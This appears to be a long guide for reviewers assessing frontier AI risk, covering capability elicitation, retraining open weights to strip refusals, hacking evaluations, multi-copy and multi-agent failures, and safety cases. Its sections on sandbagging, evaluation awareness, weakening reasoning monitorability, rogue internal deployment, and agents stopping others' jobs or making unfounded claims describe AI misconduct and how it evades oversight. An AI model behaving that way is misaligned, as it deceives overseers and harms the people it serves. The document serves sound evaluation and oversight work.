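A usable answer for the server agent might read as follows. Release candidate 4, which no longer refused harmful instructions, had a terminal and write access to 20 practice servers. It did not take over the network in any of 60 attempts, each of up to 50 million tokens. Nobody trained it on attacks. The result holds until 1 March, unless the developer changes the model or its tools sooner.

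How much skill and access testers should assume depends on who could get hold of the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires testers to match at least the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which the developer expects people to use it. While the agent runs only on the developer's own servers, the most likely attackers are an intruder or a disgruntled employee, who can write instructions but probably can't retrain the model. If the developer published the weights, testers would have to assume that somebody would retrain it.

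### From a route to harm to a threshold

Testing starts by identifying a specific way harm could happen, a step the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls risk modelling. For the server agent, an intruder might log in as an engineer, order the agent to copy a customer database, and have it delete the backups to hide the theft. The agent would need to find the database, get past its access controls, and remove the backups without crashing the servers. If the agent lacks one of these skills, the intruder has to supply it.

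Testers should not rehearse the theft on a real customer, so they choose tasks that require similar skills. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a whole practice network that takes many linked steps to compromise. AISI has found that scores vary greatly between types of hacking, so a model that fails to break encryption may still be able to exploit a badly configured server. It also recommends partial credit. An agent that completes 2 of 12 steps and one that completes 11 both score zero on an all-or-nothing test, but the second might need only a small upgrade to succeed.

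Testers should use the strongest version of the model and also the one with the fewest safeguards. The latter is often a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. Refusals can get the same score as a lack of skill, and users often find ways around them. Under the EU code, developers should give their evaluation teams such a version where appropriate, but outside reviewers often cannot get one.

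The next step is elicitation, which the code defines as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so that testers can accurately measure the full range likely to be attainable. Testers rewrite the prompts, adjust the settings, get around remaining safeguards, train the model further and build a better *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long job. The first guidance from AISI and its international partners, completed in 2026, advises outside testers to do this in repeated rounds. AISI practises on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because tuning the prompts on the final tasks would inflate the result. For most risks and methods, the EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for this work, so a developer that allowed three days should explain why that was enough.

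The result means little until the developer compares it with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that triggers an action such as stronger safeguards or a delay. The code requires measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached, and an estimate of when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. No single test measures that, so testers have to agree in advance which scores will count as reaching the threshold. For the server agent, the cutoff might be one complete takeover in 60 attempts. If the developer chose the cutoff after seeing the scores, with a launch date approaching, it would be tempted to choose one that the agent had not reached.

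In capability tests, failure is usually stronger evidence than success. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model that does badly on OpenAI's hacking tests probably lacks skills it would need for a real attack, while one that does well has not necessarily reached the "High" level. But failure is the stronger evidence only if the testers elicited the model's capabilities well and ran enough attempts.

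### What sixty failures can prove

Suppose the server agent fails to take over the practice network in 60 independent attempts. Its true success rate could still be above zero, and the reviewer wants to know how high it could be. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 0.049, so the upper limit on the true success rate is about 5% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this limit.

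Small success rates matter when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). There is also about a 30% chance that the developer's 60 attempts against the same agent would all fail.

The table combines the two calculations. It assumes that the true rate is the highest one the test leaves open.

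| Attempts without a success | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1% |

Few developers will run 30,000 attempts at one task, but an attacker might. In its provisions on protecting models from theft, the EU code describes a capable criminal group as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. In March 2026, an attempt of up to 50 million tokens on AISI's cyber tasks cost about $10 on average, so €1 million would pay for roughly 100,000 attempts.

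These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, which is rarely quite true. Suppose a 2% average success rate comes from 50 targets, where attacks on one always succeed and attacks on the other 49 always fail. An attacker who needs a particular one of the 49 will still fail after 100 attempts, but one who will accept any target is certain to succeed by trying all 50. Sixty attempts on one practice network also provide less evidence about other networks than one attempt on each of 60 networks would. Reviewers should therefore ask for separate results for each task.

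Reviewers should also ask whether an attacker could make that many attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that one of their models would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded group could do that in private, for example while searching open-source code for flaws. On a live system, 367 attempts would probably attract attention. The server agent works on live, monitored servers, so its reviewer can reasonably assume fewer attempts, unless someone could steal a copy and practise elsewhere.

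### How tools and computing power change the score

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two weeks of elicitation experiments in which staff improved a leading model's standing instructions, its tools and the way the agent handled long jobs. Its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the underlying model. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed, which would make an attack cheaper as well as more likely to succeed.

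Scaffolds built by outside developers can also make a system more capable. On SWE-bench, a public test of software repair, the best of these scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, although the gap had narrowed a year later. The 4,000 firms that buy the server agent may improve its scaffold in ways the developer never tested.

Computing power can make an even larger difference. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the model. The extra attempts each cost less than $60, and the main expense is running many tasks many times.

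AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability* (2026), measures the effect in human working time. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 to 14 hours. Small budgets cut off the longest tasks first, and these are often the tasks that matter most to a reviewer. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so tests with a small fixed budget understate progress between generations.

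AISI treats capability as a curve of performance against computing power. If the curve is still rising when the testers stop, the score is only a lower bound on what the system can do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two practice networks and found that performance kept rising with the logarithm of computing power, without a plateau.

A reviewer can use this pattern for a rough projection. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so each doubling adds a little over 5 percentage points. If the trend continued, the success rate at 100 million tokens would be about 35%, which would exceed a threshold of one in three.

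The pattern does not hold everywhere. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest limits on some software tasks too. Extra computing seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. The server agent can check its work by seeing how the servers respond. Its reviewer should ask for scores at three or more budgets and check whether the last increase in budget still improved the score.

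Scores can also be too high. A model sometimes gets the answer by cheating, for instance by breaking the rules of the exercise, and the testers then credit it with a skill it never used. For this reason, AISI has people read the transcripts of its published capability tests, which can also reveal software faults that made a capable model fail.

### Training a model to do its worst

Attackers who have a model's weights can retrain it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled team could make the larger one. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

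The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared it mainly with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level in both fields.

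In biology, the training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have revealed almost nothing about this ability. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

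The training hardly helped with hacking. Scores on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. On the practice networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

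This is probably the best published example of a ceiling test for open weights, because it examined the model an attacker could make rather than the one OpenAI planned to release. It still has weak points, several of which Wallace and colleagues list. They had fairly little training data, used basic scaffolds, and did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. OpenAI was also judging its own launch, and it used another of its own models as the comparison.

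Accounting for the period after release is harder. Nobody can recall the weights, so the 2025 result has to hold against whatever tools attackers build later. AISI's finding that older models gain less from large budgets is somewhat reassuring. But Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of open models could eventually reach a dangerous level of risk, even if each one adds only a little. So a developer should compare a model with an absolute threshold as well as with whatever is already available.

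### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of a headline

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. People disagreed about how much of an advance the model was. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

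Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of the tests measured exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, and Epoch found a clear jump in this skill.

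Some of the disagreement came from confusion about the model version. Mythos Preview had an early checkpoint and a stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April, and some of the comparisons that showed it level with GPT-5.5 had used the early one. On many of the tests, both models also scored close to the highest possible score, so the tests could not show which was stronger. That highest score may be well below 100%. For one newer test, the designers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allowed the kind of attack the test demanded.

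Finding new flaws is a different skill, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Among 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw. Epoch concluded that the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A reviewer should be equally careful with results from real use, where nobody has held the effort constant.

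Epoch's index is good for comparing models, but it doesn't establish the most a model can do. Some of its tests count only one attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts works. A reviewer could get closer to a model's limit with AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

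AISI's result could understate or overstate what the model can do. The model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so it might have done better with more. But the practice network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI also reported that the model could not complete a second practice network, which simulates an industrial control system. Epoch cites a different AISI result, in which the April version completed that network in 3 of 10 attempts. Both results are for a model called "Mythos Preview", so the name alone does not identify which result applies.

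Any such answer also goes out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace. Suppose the server agent's developer always switches to the newest model. Over four months of internal use, the tasks the agent could handle would become about 1.4 times as long at the older rate and 1.8 times as long at the revised one, so the ceiling from the original review would be too low.

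### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Testers can underestimate the most a system can do if they elicit its capabilities poorly. The estimate can also be too low because the model deliberately performs below its ability (*sandbagging*), or because it recognises that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and does worse as a result. Awareness alone does not lower a capability score, just as people who know they are sitting an exam can still do their best.

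A developer could accidentally make a model appear less capable than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mentions failed attempts to remove dangerous knowledge, which may only hide it, and training that stops a model from openly refusing tasks but leaves it quietly underperforming on them. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail official tests.

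Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran an exercise to see whether testers could catch a sandbagging model. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless a secret password appeared in the prompt, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

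The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, probably worse than random guessing would have done. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging.

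In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the team still got only two of the five right. The best detection method was to train a model on correct answers from the test itself. A single demonstration restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

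To establish the most a model can do, the reviewer can use its higher score whether or not the lower one was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train the model on examples from the test to remove any sandbagging. For the server agent, testers could give the model a correct solution to one practice intrusion and then score it on the others.

The remedy requires permission to train the model and someone who knows a correct answer, which may be impossible for tasks that no human can do. Training on demonstrations from other tests did not work. The sandbagging models in the exercise were all variants of one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tasks had clear right answers. A model that held back because of its own goals might resist the training better than one with a password, but it might also be easier to catch if it wrote down its plan.

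There was little sign in 2025 that real models were deliberately underperforming on tests, or sandbagging, unprompted. AISI ran an automated search through more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. Models can sandbag when instructed to, and AISI's detection methods became less accurate on a larger model with a harder task, partly because an honest mistake looks much like a deliberate one.

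On 2 December 2026, AISI published results from its pre-deployment tests. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), they include cases in which a model's performance changed depending on whether it was being monitored. Testers can guard against this by running the same tasks under several conditions and reporting the highest score. They can also make the test look more like ordinary work, for example by mixing staged faults into a replay of the server agent's real repair requests. These precautions are incomplete because testers cannot safely let an agent attack a real network, and a model may recognise the sealed environment they have to use instead.

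The other common precaution is to read what the model writes while it works. Many models reason in ordinary language before they act, and a plan to fail a test might show up there. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring this reasoning a promising way to catch misbehaviour but warned that it was imperfect and might not last. In a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews (introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*), AISI expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened.

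In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One measure is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网, earlier models managed problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed problems that would take about 40 minutes. Recent models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning contains when told to, although AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

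Deciding to get a test question wrong probably takes much less thought than solving a 40-minute maths problem. Clean transcripts were reasonable evidence against sandbagging when models had to write out most of their thinking, but they are weaker evidence now. If the server agent's developer relies mainly on transcripts, the reviewer should also ask for the agent's scores after training on correct answers, and for an explanation of any large difference from the original scores.

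## Estimating the combined influence of all copies and uses

Testers usually measure one copy of an agent at a time, but a developer may deploy hundreds of thousands. Suppose one copy of the server agent carries out 10,000 test actions without doing any harm. Dividing 3 by the number of actions, as before, shows that up to 3 in 10,000 of its actions could still be harmful. One copy taking 50 actions a day would then do harm at most about once every 67 days. If 4,000 customers run 50 copies each, that rate would mean up to 3,000 harmful actions a day. Testing one copy also can't reveal whether the copies would fail together, get in each other's way, or each leave a safety check to another.

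"Combined influence" is a working term for the effect that all copies and uses of a system could have together. The term doesn't appear in official frameworks. The European Commission's code refers to reach, scalability, affordances and numbers of users. Sharkey and colleagues use "extent of system distribution" for the number of people a system interacts with and how closely it is tied into other systems.

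### The reviewer's inventory

A reviewer can build the estimate from eight items. The answers below are invented for the server agent.

| Item | Question for the developer | Answer for the server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | How many run at once, at the peak? | 200,000 |
| Users | Who gives instructions, and who else depends on the results? | 12,000 engineers, and everyone who uses their firms' services |
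| Tools and permissions | What can a copy change without asking? | Any server at its own firm, but not the backups |
| Critical systems | Which copies work where a failure could endanger lives or essential services? | Those at 40 hospitals and 15 banks |
| Human approval | What share of actions does a person approve, and how long does each approval take? | 1%, at about a minute each |
| Other AI systems | Which other agents can send it messages or use the same resources? | All other copies, through a shared update channel, and customers' coding agents |
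| The developer's own work | Does it touch the training, testing or monitoring of other models? | Yes, it maintains the servers that hold the training data |
| Beliefs and decisions | Who relies on what it writes? | Engineers who read its incident reports |

The developer should give peak numbers because faults often occur at the same time. For example, a flaw in a popular program could set all 200,000 copies to work in the same hour.

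At one firm, 50 copies of an AI system take 2,500 actions a day. If a person spent a minute approving each one, the work would take almost 42 hours a day, so the firm would need more than five full-time staff, or engineers would start approving actions without reading them. One engineer can easily check 25 actions a day, or 1%, but the other 99% then go ahead without a person's approval, so the reviewer should ask which actions are in the 1%.

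Permissions that let a copy affect every customer deserve the most attention. A copy that can post to a shared update channel, where other copies act on what it posts, has more influence than one with full control of a single firm's servers.

### From an error rate to a daily total

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of copies by the number of actions each one takes and the share of actions that do harm. If 200,000 copies each take 50 actions a day, they take 10 million actions a day. If one action in a million does harm, there are about ten harmful actions a day, or 3,650 a year.

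The reviewer should repeat the calculation for each kind of harm. If most of the ten daily incidents each waste an hour of an engineer's time, customers may accept them. But if one incident in a thousand permanently destroys data, that will happen to a customer about once every 100 days.

To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million actions are harmful, testers need to observe about 3 million actions and find no harmful ones. A single copy working at its normal pace would take 164 years to perform that many, but 10,000 copies on practice servers could do it in six days.

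If the errors are independent, the daily total stays close to ten, with a standard deviation of about 3. It would exceed 20 on only about one day in 600, so a support team can plan for the errors.

### When the copies share a flaw

Copies of one model have the same weights and usually the same instructions and updates, so their errors may not be independent. Suppose an unusual log entry makes every copy take one harmful action, and such an entry reaches all 200,000 copies on one day in 20,000. The long-run average is still ten harmful actions a day, but there would probably be none for years and then 200,000 in one day. The chance of such a day in any given year is about 1.8%.

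Even a slight tendency for copies to fail together makes the daily total of harms vary much more. Let *n* be the number of copies, *p* the chance that a copy does harm on a given day, and *ρ* the correlation between any two copies. If each copy does harm at most once a day, the variance of the daily total is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. Here *n* is 200,000 and *p* is 0.00005, so the average is ten harms a day regardless of *ρ*. The standard deviation is about 3 if *ρ* is zero and about 45 if *ρ* is 0.001.

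A reviewer is unlikely to be able to measure such a small correlation before release. Identifying what the copies share, such as a model version, an update channel, a password system or a cloud provider, is more practical. Attackers also benefit from these similarities, because a message that tricks one copy will probably trick many others.

Identical agents can crowd onto the same option and leave others unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had nine jobs waiting and two options, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. When the agents saw a shared record of an earlier success, they all chose the larger option in all 24 runs. They completed six jobs and left the other two places empty. The loss was small, but if 200,000 server agents all reacted to an alert by restarting the same service, they could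 cause an outage.

### The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures

Two expensive failures of ordinary software show what a shared flaw or a single bad change can do. AI caused neither of them.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, it sent its customers a file of new detection rules, which were separate from the product's AI. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made the software look for a 21st input when there were only 20. The mismatch had existed since February, but the release tests, a stress test and several earlier updates didn't expose it because none of them made the software read the 21st input.

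The file was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and attributes the wide impact to the number of CrowdStrike customers that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the insurer Parametrix estimated Fortune 500 companies' losses at $5.4 billion and found that one in four had suffered a disruption. A reviewer who looked only at the share of machines would have badly underestimated the software's influence.

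Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through a trading system that ran on only eight servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician installed new trading code on seven of the servers and missed the eighth. Certain orders then activated an old function on that server. Knight had stopped using the function in 2003, and because of a later change, it no longer detected when an order had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the function turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

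Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. It didn't require a second technician to check the installation. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses both failures to dispute Google DeepMind's claim that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In each case, privileged access and one change that got past ordinary checks were enough. This is a familiar problem with software, and good engineering practice already addresses it, but the server agent would have privileged access at 4,000 firms and would make changes all day. Its reviewer should therefore ask which changes can reach every copy at once,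 and whether each limit stops the agents automatically or only alerts someone.

### Why a safe agent may not make a safe team

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether groups of agents behave as well as single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers tested five models and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

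In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the results show which one the agents prioritized.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test included 28 sepsis patients, so the team's programs missed 16 or 17 more on average. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

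The second job was to build a program that recommends news articles while keeping out misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A reviewer therefore can't estimate a team's score by subtracting a standard amount from a single agent's score.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the news results less well.

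The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to give the team a written safety specification. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The study covers only Claude models, and in its two main jobs the agents must choose between safety and another goal, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

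Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. In every scenario, they compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message each other.

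| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release queue (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

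Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. In the computing-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Other agents were too aggressive. OpenAI and Alibaba agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

Better instructions could reverse the result. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from about 71% to 95%, well above its coordinator's, when agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. But each setting needed its own fix. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but putting a lead in charge of checkout made almost no difference to group orders, where blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages worked much better.

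Together, the studies are good evidence that a reviewer should see tests of the arrangement customers will use, with the same number of agents, roles and means of communication. For the server agent, that means running 50 copies on one practice network, and also having agents from two firms share a cloud server. The reviewer should ask who checks the whole network after each copy has finished its own repair. If every copy does, Srinivasan and colleagues' results give reason for doubt, because telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap.

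### Use inside the developer

During its four months on the developer's own servers, the server agent has few copies and few users, but it may have more influence there than it ever will at a customer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal models often have access to training systems, safety tests, security controls and the weights of other models. A model that corrupted training data or a safety test could affect every copy of the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a developer may let internal systems start training runs and direct other AI systems, though it would never let a customer's copy do either.

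Developers already depend on work done by AI. Anthropic reported heavy internal use of Claude Opus 4.6 for coding and generating data. It said one way the model could contribute to a catastrophe was by altering safety research, either by accident or in pursuit of a dangerous goal, though it did not believe the model had such goals. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents carried out a safety research project on their own. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. If agents produce safety research this quickly, people may struggle to check it all.

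*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the finding that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR did not claim that this had happened. But monitoring inside companies does have gaps. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi, notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

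Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions that a reviewer can use almost unchanged:

- What share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to its internally deployed models?
- Do they usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
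- How many employees have access, and at what level of seniority?

The reviewer should also ask what "internal" covers. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether it meant the AI laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.

### Influence on beliefs and decisions

A system can also have a large effect through what people read. The EU code treats harmful manipulation as a risk when it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. For a large population, a reviewer can multiply the number of people by the average change in their beliefs or choices. But a single piece of bad advice to a minister or a bank's chief risk officer may have a large effect, so the number of users is a poor measure of influence in such cases.

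Suppose 20 million people ask a chatbot about an election, and its answers change the vote of one person in 500, always in favour of the same party. That party gains 40,000 votes. Human advisers tend to lean in different directions, so their influence partly cancels out, but copies of one model may all lean the same way.

An ordinary test would almost certainly miss this effect. In a trial with 1,000 volunteers, the chatbot would change about two votes, far too few to distinguish from chance. In a two-party race with roughly equal support, researchers would need about 980,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 percentage points. So a small trial that finds "no significant effect" is weak evidence about a product with millions of users. The reviewer should ask for the largest effect that the trial could have missed and multiply it by the expected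 number of users. The result is only an upper estimate, since people also hear other views and may change their minds again.

A system can influence people who never use it. In Srinivasan and colleagues' news task, choosing the 50 most-viewed articles would have produced a list that was 72% misinformation. An agent that builds such a recommender affects everyone who reads the recommended articles, even though only a few programmers give the agent instructions.

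Agents can also mislead the people and agents they work with. In the group bookings studied by Paliskara and colleagues, 58% of the Opus 5 teams' runs and 53% of the Sonnet 5 teams' contained at least one claim about a person that the agent had no basis for. Opus 5 identified these claims for both sets of teams, including its own. The researchers did not check its judgements against those of humans or establish that these claims made the bookings worse. The server agent could similarly mislead an engineer by leaving a failed repair out of an incident report, and the engineer might then approve the next action based on that report.

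### Whether anyone can forecast reach

Developers can reasonably object that nobody knows before a product's release how widely people will use it. A developer that forecasts 4,000 customers might get 400 or 40,000, and customers will find uses that the developer never considered. Under the EU code, companies should take current adoption rates into account, but past growth is a poor guide to the adoption of a new kind of product.

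A developer doesn't need an accurate forecast if it can limit a system's reach and repeat the review before raising the limit. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before each new stage of deployment, because a sudden increase in distribution also suddenly expands what a system can do.

Suppose the server agent's developer starts with 20,000 copies, which together take a million actions a day. If the true rate of harm is one in a million, about 30 harmful actions will occur in the first 30 days, and the developer can investigate before deploying more copies. If there are none in 30 million actions, the rate is probably no higher than one in 10 million. Even 200,000 copies would then cause at most about one harmful action a day. This assumes that the developer would notice every harmful action and that later customers will use the agent much as the first ones did.

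A month without incidents is much less reassuring about flaws that all copies share. A trigger that occurs on one day in 20,000 has a 99.85% chance of not occurring in 30 days. The cap still helps, because if the trigger did occur, 20,000 copies would fail instead of 200,000.

A cap on copies also isn't enough. Knight Capital had only eight servers, so it needed an automatic limit on trading. CrowdStrike's update reached less than 1% of Windows machines, and limiting how many critical services received it at once would have helped more than a cap on copies. The server agent's developer could cap the number of copies, the actions each may take per hour and the number of hospitals and banks among the first customers. Raising any of these caps should require a new review.

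Caps on a system's use work only while the developer controls access to it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run as many copies as they can afford, so reviewers have to consider the widest plausible use before release.

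## Judging the evidence that the system is safe

The server agent's reviewer now has test scores, an inventory of copies and permissions, and a list of caps. A test score is evidence of safety only if a sound argument connects it to what will happen on real servers. For example, the agent's 60 failed attempts to take over a practice network are reassuring only if the practice network resembles real ones.

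A safety case sets out in writing the argument that a system is safe, so that other people can challenge it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published such arguments, and outside reviewers have shown where they are weak.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false. *Evidence* is a test result, a record or an analysis. An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Suppose the server agent's developer wants to show that the agent will not leak customer records. A small safety case might look like this:

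- Main claim: During its four months of internal use, the agent will not send customer records outside the company, even if it tries.
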